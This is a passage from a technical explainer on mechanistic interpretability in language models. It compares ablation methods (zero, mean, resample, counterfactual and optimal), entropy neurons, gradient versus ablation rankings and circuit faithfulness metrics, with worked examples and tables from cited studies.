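The researchers then subtracted selected features from the stream and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the removals changed answers without garbling the text.

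Selection explains part of the gap between the first two groups, because the gradient ranking already uses the model's answers. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features still flipped more than the probe-only features, but the gap was smaller (12.2% versus 8.5%).

They also ran a comparison in which every feature set had 16 members, averaged over five runs. It includes the effect of removing the entire probe direction:

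| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features contributing most to the probe's reading, with activation taken into account | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features best aligned with the probe by weights alone | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Removing the whole direction changes many answers, so the direction affects the output. Alignment with it is informative, since even ranking features by weights alone does much better than chance. But weights alone are a poor guide to which features produce the effect. The features selected by weight have a small effect, which a weak intervention can't explain because they make up a larger part of the stream than the shared features do (13.9% of its length, against 5.7%).

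The result in the second row complicates the claim in the paper's title. A score that takes activation into account is closer to local alignment as defined here than a score based on weights. Intervening on the features chosen by this score changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction, although only 3 of the 16 features were also among the best aligned by weights. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against ranking components by their weights, but weaker evidence against ranking them by what they write. What components write along a direction does seem able to be a good guide to their effect once an intervention has shown that the direction matters. The phrase boundaries in BERT show that this can't be assumed.

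The 16 shared features in Tiwari and colleagues' study push the model towards answering "True", whether or not the statement is true. In a sample of 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Factual accuracy, already low because the model was told to answer incorrectly, fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues don't claim to have found features that make the model honest.

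The study covers one main probe at one layer of one model. The autoencoder also reconstructs the real activations imperfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89, so part of what the model computes at layer 20 lies outside the features that the researchers could rank or remove.

### Components that matter without pointing at the answer

Conversely, a component that writes nothing towards the answer may still be needed for it. The clearest cases are at earlier positions in the text, where a write has no direct effect on the final prediction.

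Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, give an example from the IOI task in Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. At the end of training, Pythia 160M had an average logit difference of 3.79 in favour of the correct name. The researchers then replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with the stream from a sentence that had "Alice" in that place. The logit difference fell to −0.33, so on average the model gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit.

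One likely route from the second "John" to the prediction is head 8.9. At the end of the sentence, this head puts 93% of its attention on that "John" and lowers the name's logit. But the experiment doesn't isolate this route, because replacing the whole stream affects every component that reads it.

The effect also depends on the stage of training. At step 2,000, when Pythia 160M still tended to give the repeated name the higher logit, the same replacement raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.20. Information at the second "John" hurt performance on the task then but later became essential.

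Direct logit attribution can miss a component's large effect even when the component writes at the last position in the last layer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how this happens with entropy neurons, which earlier researchers had noticed in GPT-2. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but they barely affect any token's logit directly.

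The explanation lies in the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 independent directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on the logits, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. What they do change is the length of the stream, and hence the normalisation factor $\sigma$. Suppose a neuron's write $\mathbf{v}$ satisfies $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{v} \approx 0$ for every token $t$, and adding it raises the factor from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. Leaving out constants, each logit becomes

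$$\text{logit}'_t \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\text{logit}_t .$$

All logit differences shrink by the same proportion, so the order of the tokens stays the same but the model becomes less confident. On the IOI task, for instance, a 20% increase in $\sigma$ would reduce a logit difference of 3.56 to 2.97. The model would still favor "Mary" over "John", but by about 19 to 1 instead of 35 to 1.

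To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with $\sigma$ fixed at its original value. Fixing $\sigma$ made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the final layer, but for the six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. No later layers are involved, so the normalisation must be responsible. Direct logit attribution keeps $\sigma$ fixed and would therefore miss most of these neurons' effect.

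GPT-2 small becomes very confident in its predictions once it detects a repeated passage. Neuron 2378 in layer 11 is active on such text and reduces that confidence. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its earlier average, the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

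Counting only how often the top token changes would therefore show little effect from ablating this neuron, even though measuring probability or loss could show a large one.

The paper also describes neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. If the correct and incorrect tokens are equally common, the change cancels in the logit difference, so even a large effect on the model's overall predictions could go unnoticed.

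Later work suggests that entropy neurons can sometimes change the answer too. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements followed by a prompt to repeat them, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". A model can copy "Japanese" from the context or answer "English" from what it learned in training. In Phi-1.5, setting 12 entropy neurons to their average activations made the model switch from "English" to "Japanese".

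That example is unusual, because only 0.4% of the answers that Phi-1.5 originally gave from its own knowledge switched to the context when Tighidet and colleagues ablated the entropy neurons, compared with 0.2% when they ablated random sets of neurons of the same size. The shift was clearer among answers that originally matched neither source, of which 2.5% switched to the context, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. Ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers than ablating nearly all of the 100 random sets did, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. The evidence was weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where about 8 or 9 of every 100 random sets had at least as large an effect.

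### How closely cheap scores track measured effects

If a component can be aligned but have little effect on the output, or have a large effect with little alignment, then how often this happens matters. An alignment score that usually ranked components correctly by their effect would still be useful for deciding which to ablate first.

Alignment and ablation sometimes agree about a component's role but not about the size of its effect. Dahiya and Blondin searched three Pythia models for the head that most helps the model prefer the correct name in the IOI task. They replaced each head's output with an average and chose the head whose replacement most reduced the logit difference. In all three models, the chosen head also wrote strongly against the repeated name, as its role would suggest.

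| Model | Head | Head's projection onto the repeated name's output direction | Fall in logit difference when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 8.9 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | 12.12 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia 1B | 11.0 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

The head in the largest model has the strongest projection and the smallest effect. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and projections may not be fully comparable across model sizes. Still, the projections would have predicted these effects poorly. All three models also continued to rank the correct name higher on most prompts (78%, 90% and 99%).

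Whole sentences in a model's written reasoning allow a similar comparison. The easily computed score here is how much attention a sentence receives. This differs from alignment but raises the same question of whether a high score shows an effect on the output. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to ten difficult maths problems, written by a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 model. They noticed that certain attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Each sentence's score was the average attention these heads gave it from later in the text.

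A sentence's effect was measured by having the model continue its solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. The comparison used only those continuations from before the sentence in which the model wrote something with a different meaning, and measured how much the original sentence changed the chance of each later sentence appearing. The average rank correlation between attention and effect was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30), and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions.

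Bogdan and colleagues take this as support for their score, while acknowledging that the correlation is weak to moderate. It is too weak to identify the important sentences in any one solution, because attention accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the effect's ranking. But the measured effects are noisy, which would lower the correlation even if attention were a good guide to influence. When the researchers instead measured effects by blocking all attention to a sentence, the results correlated with the resampling results at only 0.20. If two direct measures of influence agree no better than that, we can't conclude much from the 0.22 correlation about how well attention predicts influence.

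They also tested the receiver heads by ablating 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the heads with the highest receiver scores, and to 37% when they chose mostly lower-scoring heads from the same layers. With 256 heads ablated, the accuracies were 49% and 53% respectively, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. High-scoring heads therefore matter more than average, but the difference is modest and became clear only when they ablated more than a quarter of the heads.

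Gradients should do better than a purely local score because their calculation includes every later layer. A gradient therefore gives some evidence of whether a write survives and whether the model uses it, but only for very small changes. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradients with ablation in four-layer transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model has 20 components (16 heads and 4 MLP layers). Ye ranked them by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and again by how much fixing each component's output at its average reduced accuracy on lists longer than those in training.

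For reversal, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72. For sorting, the average was 0.27, and the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across models that differed only in their random seed. Setting outputs to zero instead of their average gave similar results. Components in early layers tended to have large gradients but little individual effect, while those in the last layer tended to have small gradients but a large individual effect. Ye calls the first kind Gradient Bloats and the second Hidden Heroes.

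On the reversal task, removing the two most extreme Heroes reduced accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 10 for the two most extreme Bloats. Ye defined the groups by how far a component's ablation rank differed from its gradient rank, so the Heroes were bound to rank high on ablation, which makes this comparison less informative than it looks.

In the sorting task, removing the Bloats lowered accuracy by 25 points, compared with 14 for the Heroes. Removing one Bloat at a time lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.1 points, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In one model, removing them individually slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

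Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the loss from a whole group with the average loss from one member. The models had about 3.5 Bloat heads each, so adding up the individual losses would predict a fall of roughly 11 points, and the excess is probably closer to fourfold. That is still a big discrepancy, and it changes the interpretation of the low correlation because the large gradients belonged to components that the model needed as a group. Anyone who removed them one at a time would have concluded that they were dispensable and that the gradients were wrong.

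## What replaces an ablated component

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else, and the choice of replacement determines what the experiment tests. Ye found similar results whether the replacement was the component's average output or zero, but other experiments have found large differences between the two.

### The common substitutes

Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on input $x$, and let $M(x, a)$ be the model's prediction when the experimenter sets that activation to $a$ and recomputes everything after it. $M(x)$ is the prediction of the intact model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare these substitutes:

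| Method | What replaces $a(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\bar{a} = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[a(X')]$, the average over a reference distribution $D$ |
| Resample ablation | $a(X')$, where $X'$ is a random input from $D$, independent of $x$ |
| Counterfactual ablation | $a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a copy of $x$ with the relevant details changed |
| Optimal ablation | $a^* = \arg\min_a \, \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$ |

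Zero ablation needs no data, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components. Nothing in training makes zero mean "no information".

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that, on average, keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. They measure closeness with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and larger the more they differ. No formula gives the best constant, so they start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

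No substitute that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random substitute's expected loss is an average of the expected losses from many constants, and the best constant's is no higher than that average. This argument doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because $\pi(x)$ depends on $x$. On the IOI task, $\pi$ replaces the names with random ones and keeps the rest of the sentence, so the substitute still carries information about the sentence.

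A mean can still carry information about an individual prompt. Li and Janson compute a separate mean at each token position, and the IOI prompts vary in length, so the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would come from that prompt alone and would identify it. They avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

An experimenter can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector and $\mathbf{u}$ is a direction of length 1, directional ablation gives

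$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u} .$$

Removing the part of $\mathbf{h} = (5, 2)$ that lies along $\mathbf{u} = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 2)$. Elazar and colleagues applied this operation repeatedly to remove grammatical information from BERT. The operation is zero ablation along one direction, so it also removes any constant amount the model normally has there. Adding back $m\mathbf{u}$, where $m$ is the average of $\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{u}$, gives mean ablation along that direction. Li and Janson suggest learning the added constant instead, which gives optimal ablation.

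### A component that outputs 5 ± 1

Suppose a component outputs 6 on half of its inputs and 4 on the other half. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x) .$$

Here $\mu$ is 5 and $\delta(x)$ is 1 or −1. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

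How much this matters depends on how later layers use the component's output. In one network, a later component adds 10 to the logit difference whenever it receives more than 3. It receives either 4 or 6, so it adds 10 on every input. In another network, the right answer is "yes" when the component outputs 6 and "no" when it outputs 4, and the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is $4(a - 5)$, where $a$ is the component's output. This network uses only the output's deviation from 5.

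| Substitute | Network that uses the constant: logit difference | Network that uses the deviation: average logit difference for the right answer | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 100% | 0.02 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Resample | 10 | 0 | 50% | 2.02 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, treating "yes" and "no" as the only two tokens.

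In the network that uses the constant, zero ablation eliminates the behaviour and mean ablation has no effect. Both results are correct. The network fails if the component outputs zero, but it would work just as well with a fixed 5 in the component's place, so it doesn't need the component to provide any information about the input.

In the network that uses the deviation, the three substitutes give the same accuracy and average logit difference but very different losses. With the mean, the network assigns about equal probability to "yes" and "no", which is appropriate when information is missing. Zero is far below 5, so the network assigns high probability to "no" on every input. Resampling supplies the wrong value half the time. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from feeding the model false information "spoofing". An ablation meant to measure deletion can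 easily measure spoofing as well.

A neuron might be inactive on every prompt in the target task but have an average activation of 5 on general text. Zero ablation would then change nothing, while mean ablation using the general-text average would turn the neuron on where it is normally off. Mean ablation is therefore not fully specified until the researcher says which inputs the average covers.

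Zero and mean ablation can also give the same misleading result. Suppose a component outputs 3 or −3 equally often, and the next component uses only the square of that number, which is always 9. The mean output is 0, so both methods change the square to 0 and make the first component's information look essential, even though replacing its output with a constant 3 would change nothing. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the model's output is linear in the activation and the loss is squared distance, but squaring is not linear, and neither are most operations in a transformer.

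*Thinking Sparks!* deliberately uses zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is completely off, so it treats a large effect as evidence of necessity only under complete removal. Wang, Liu and colleagues also zero the neurons they suppress, so any loss of accuracy could partly come from losing the neurons' average activations.

### How far the methods disagree in real models

The methods often agree when a component is very important. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of disabling five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their importance to GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between random subsets of the data. A more general measure fell by 1.0% under both methods. In *Beyond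 Importance* (2026), which splits GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components, the first MLP layer ranked highest for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in activations from another prompt.

Zero and mean ablation can also agree simply because the average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on units that respond to grammar. The resulting losses of accuracy had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five families, the average activation was around 0.0001 or less, so the two methods made almost the same change to the model. The choice of method did matter in GPT-2, which was a much better test because its average activations were often well away from zero.

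In a single forum post from May 2026, an independent researcher reported a more striking disagreement between zero and mean ablation in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and picked out a feature that responds to repeated words. The test inputs were 2,000 sequences in which token A is followed by B and later appears again, at which point the model should predict B. Zero-ablating head L12H3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that this head drives the feature, but mean-ablating it raised the activation by 7%. No head in the layer produced a comparable reduction under mean ablation.

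The head may contribute a fairly constant amount that the feature needs, as in the first network above. Setting the head's output to zero may also have put the model in a state that never occurred in training. But the mean result doesn't show that the head is uninvolved either. The researcher averaged the head's output over the test sequences, all of which contain a repeat, so the average may preserve part of the repetition signal. Averaging over sequences without repeats would have been a better test. The experiment covers one feature in one model, and its author warned against relying on the exact effect sizes.

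In a broader comparison on the IOI task, Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

| Substitute | Average loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
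| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation necessarily has the lowest loss of the methods whose substitute ignores the input, but the gap is large. For the median component, a better constant removes about two thirds of the apparent effect under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess to spoofing, but their definition is broad enough to include the loss of the constant 5 in the first network. A researcher who regards supplying that constant as part of the component's function would count some of the excess as a real effect.

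The rankings matter more than the sizes of the losses for deciding which components to study. Optimal ablation ranks components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, while zero ablation ranks them quite differently. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, because they consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier method when a suitable $\pi$ exists. But this is only agreement between two methods, neither of which is a ground truth. Average loss under counterfactual ablation is also more than eight times that under optimal ablation, a larger difference than the median indicates, so the two must disagree sharply about a minority of components.

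Resampling works worst when prompts differ in structure. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Every prompt has the same structure, so a resampled activation comes from the matching place in another sentence. IOI prompts follow several templates, so an activation from the same position in another prompt may belong to an unrelated word. Resampling therefore harms performance relatively little on Greater-Than and a lot on IOI, and this difference reflects the prompts more than the components.

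Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared methods by how little they degraded a model. They disabled randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of four transformers. Besides the usual substitutes they tried each neuron's most common activation, which they call peak ablation. With half of these neurons disabled, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token changed as follows:

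| Substitute | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1% |
| Peak | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Resampled from random characters | 27.0% |
| Resampled from random tokens | 26.1% |
| Resampled from generated text | 17.9% |

Peak ablation performed best most often across the experiments, but its lead over mean and zero ablation was small. In an image model, the three were statistically indistinguishable. Most of the neurons tested have activations centred near zero, which explains why these three methods differ so little. Resampling was usually much worse, but with 90% of attention neurons disabled in RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method.

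Low degradation is a good criterion for shrinking a model, which is one use Pochinkov and colleagues have in mind. It is indirect evidence about necessity, because they chose the neurons at random. Their results show which substitutes do the least extra damage, but not which ones let researchers correctly identify the components a task depends on.

### Six choices behind a published score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in an ablation experiment, including the substitute. The paper studies circuits, which are sets of components and connections that researchers believe carry out a task, such as the 26 heads for IOI. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own.

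| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
| Where to intervene | A whole component, one connection between two components, or an entire path from input to output |
| Substitute | Zero, mean, resampled activation or noise |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those where the circuit says a component is inactive |
| Direction | Disrupt a normal run, or restore normal activity in a run on an altered prompt |
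| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Seven earlier studies that they reviewed all used different combinations.

What an experiment tests depends on which components it changes and whether it disrupts or restores them. Disrupting the circuit tests whether it is necessary, and disrupting everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Restoring the circuit's normal activations in a run on an altered prompt also tests sufficiency, but less strictly, because those activations can also affect the output through connections outside the circuit.

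A set of heads can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model retained about 70% of the full model's accuracy when all the other heads were zeroed, yet zeroing that set reduced accuracy by less than 6%. According to the paper, a high score for the retained heads can reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that were interfering.

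Wang, Variengien and colleagues originally reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They used their three-name averages to ablate the heads outside the circuit, and also the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Miller and colleagues varied the details of this test:

- Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the score, with a median well over 100%. The circuit alone then favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.
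- Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads but not when they cut connections.
- Ablating at every token position, without the exceptions the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score.
- Using more prompts to compute the average steadily raised it.
- The score was higher when the order of the names was BABA than when it was ABBA, where A is the indirect object.

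The connection-level result is the hardest to reconcile with the circuit, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues specified the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. The test closest to their hypothesis is therefore among those that give a score over 100%.

The score also depends on the order of averaging and division. Wang, Variengien and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives a much higher figure. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85%, but the average of the ratios is 288%, because the second prompt's small denominator makes its ratio 500%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts, presumably for this reason. Small denominators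 don't explain all of the variation, though, because the middle half of the scores was also widely spread. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Two other circuits showed similar sensitivity. One completes argument names in Python documentation, in a small attention-only model. Its connection-level score was much higher with averaging than with resampling, and it dropped sharply when the specified token positions were taken into account. The drop suggests that the model performs important computation at positions outside the circuit.

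The other circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Ablating the entire model with average activations gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Ablating it with resampled activations gives 0%, because they always come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so supply a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original researchers, who were trying to find where the model recalls facts and did not claim to have a complete circuit.

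### Does a clear question settle the method?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts can't determine the right circuit, because the ablation method partly defines the task. They demonstrate this with Tracr models, small transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program. One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in it receives information from the input but uses only each token's position.

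The positional information at a given position is the same in every prompt, so a connection that carries it looks unnecessary under resampling, which preserves the information, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had used zero ablation to define the correct set of connections, then tested three search algorithms that rely on resampling or an approximation to it, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. After Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the correct set as well, and adjusted two of the algorithms to work with connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

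Li and Janson are more optimistic that there is a right method. They argue that there is only one answer to how well a model could possibly perform a task without a given component. The experimenter must change only that component, and the substitute must carry no information about the input. If two such substitutes give different losses, the one with the higher loss must be doing some harm beyond removing the component, so the lowest loss is the right measure.

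Miller and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend zero ablation for a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation for one who takes that decision as given. Stating the question carefully resolves some disagreements. But replacing a component's output with its average over general web text would also remove the information that a name should come next. Their recommendation is therefore about which information to remove, and zero ablation is only one way to remove it.

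Choosing a replacement is harder when two methods remove the same information. Mean ablation gives the model's prediction at the component's average activation, while resampling many times and averaging gives the average of its predictions at many activations. These results agree if the later layers respond linearly and can differ greatly if they don't. Asking whether the model needs the component's information doesn't determine which method to use. Li and Janson's question does determine a method, but only because it is about the best possible performance without that information. Someone who wanted to know how the model typically behaves without it could reasonably choose a different method.

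Li and Janson acknowledge that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is correct. They also note that an optimal constant may bring out a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because idle mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup heads in the IOI circuit are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

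In Li and Janson's circuit experiments, the published, hand-built IOI circuit looks fairly close to the best possible or far from it, depending on what replaces the rest of the model. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit they found of the same size had 29% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, circuits no larger than the hand-built one had 84% to 85% lower loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, reasoning that careful manual work probably found the important parts. That reasoning assumes that the hand-built circuit is roughly right, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

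### What the experimenter recomputes

After inserting the substitute, Li and Janson rerun every later component on its changed inputs, which gives the total effect.

If the experimenter sends the edited stream straight to the output layer, later components cannot respond to the edit, so the experiment measures only a direct effect. In the earlier example with components A and B, this method would miss everything B does in response to A. Cutting only the connection from a component to the output has the same limitation, whereas cutting all of its outgoing connections is equivalent to ablating the component.

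Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, is explicit about taking the direct route. The task uses strings that mix several kinds of brackets, each of which must balance separately. To know which brackets can come next, a model can keep track of the depth of each kind, meaning how many are still open. Singh trained a one-layer transformer that did this perfectly on the validation strings, and then trained linear probes to read the depths from its hidden states. The main direction in a probe's weights served as the direction $\mathbf{w}$ to remove:

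$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w} ,$$

with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. The share of strings with every prediction correct collapsed to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh edited only the final hidden states and passed them through the decoder, the linear layer that produces the predictions, without running the transformer again.

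This is good evidence that the decoder reads the direction. The experiment doesn't test whether the attention heads or the MLP use depth in their calculations, so it doesn't fully support Singh's claim that the representation is necessary for the model's "internal computation". Singh also infers from the collapse that the model has no alternative encoding to compensate. A second copy of the depth in the same hidden state could have made the loss smaller, but no later component ran to compensate for the damage. Singh suggests intervening in the middle of a network as the next step.

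The operation removes the average of $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ as well as its variation. If $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ were normally 5 ± 1, the decoder would lose the 5 too. Each of the decoder's outputs has to cross a fixed threshold, so losing a constant could flip predictions by itself. Adding the average back would show how much of the collapse comes from missing depth information. The accuracy measure is also very strict. A model that independently got each of 50 positions right 95% of the time would get only about 8% of whole strings right.

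Assuming that the experimenter does recompute every later layer, the substitutes compare as follows:

| Replacement | Question answered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component contributes nothing at all? | Mistaking the loss of a constant for the loss of information about the input |
| Mean | Does the component's variation across the chosen inputs matter? | Averaging over inputs that all share the information under test, which leaves it in place |
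| Resampled activation | What happens if the component carries information about a different input? | Counting the harm from wrong information as harm from missing information |
| Counterfactual activation | Do the details that differ between the two prompts matter? | Treating a component as idle when it handles something the prompts have in common |
| Optimal constant | How well can the model do with the best fixed value in the component's place? | Crediting the model with a mechanism it does not normally use |
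| Vector with one direction removed | Does the model use what lies along this direction? | Removing the average along the direction and blaming the lost variation |

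## When ablation puts the model in an abnormal state

Training fits a model's later layers to the activations that ordinary text produces, but ablating a component can give those layers inputs unlike those in training. If the model then fails, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the component's information.

Suppose that only one later neuron reads the component that outputs 4 on half of its inputs and 6 on the other half. When the component outputs $a$, the neuron computes $\max(0, 3-a)$ and subtracts four times the result from the logit difference. On normal inputs the neuron outputs zero, so whether the component outputs 4 or 6 doesn't affect the answer. Setting $a$ to zero makes the neuron output 3 and lowers the logit difference by 12, while setting $a$ to its mean of 5 changes nothing. A researcher who tried only zero ablation would conclude that the component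 is essential to the task.

### Extreme activations and total collapse

Large language models can contain a few massive activations, which are entries of the residual stream hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Suppose that at some position the stream has 4,096 entries, all of size about 1 except for one that is close to 1,000 on every input. Many models divide the stream by its root mean square, about 15.7 in this case, before passing it to each layer. If an experimenter zeroes the large entry, the divisor drops to about 1, and every other entry reaches the next layer nearly 16 times larger than usual. Replacing the large entry with its average of 1,000 instead would change almost nothing.

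A super weight is a single parameter with disproportionate influence on the model, typically because it helps create a massive activation. Zeroing it changes one number out of billions but disrupts everything that depends on the activation's normal size.

If ablating a component leaves the model unable to produce coherent text, the model will fail any test, so failing a coding test is no evidence that the component does anything specific to code. This is a particular risk when researchers suppress many neurons at once, because a single neuron that feeds a massive activation could account for the whole effect. Such a neuron could also have a very high local alignment score, since its write would make up most of its layer's update wherever it was active.

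### How often interventions leave the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that abnormal states are common, partly on geometric grounds. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that for any convex region other than a box aligned with the axes, some swap of this kind produces a point outside the region.

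They also tested three methods on real language models:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation vector
- replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction or subspace where swapping activations between two prompts changes the output as the researcher predicts

They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to turn into another. For all three methods, the altered vectors were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural vectors was. They didn't test zero or mean ablation, but either can have the same problem, as in the example above, where the component never outputs 0 or 5 on a normal input.

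### Harmless and misleading divergence

An abnormal activation is harmless if nothing later in the model responds to the abnormality. If the next layer multiplies the vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with $W\mathbf{v} = 0$, then $W(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}) = W\mathbf{h}$ however long $\mathbf{v}$ is. An unusual magnitude also doesn't matter if later layers use only the sign of the value.

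Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how divergence can mislead. It reads four numbers and has three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural inputs, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The intervention adds this difference to the class B inputs to make the network assign them to class A.

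| State | Input | Units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
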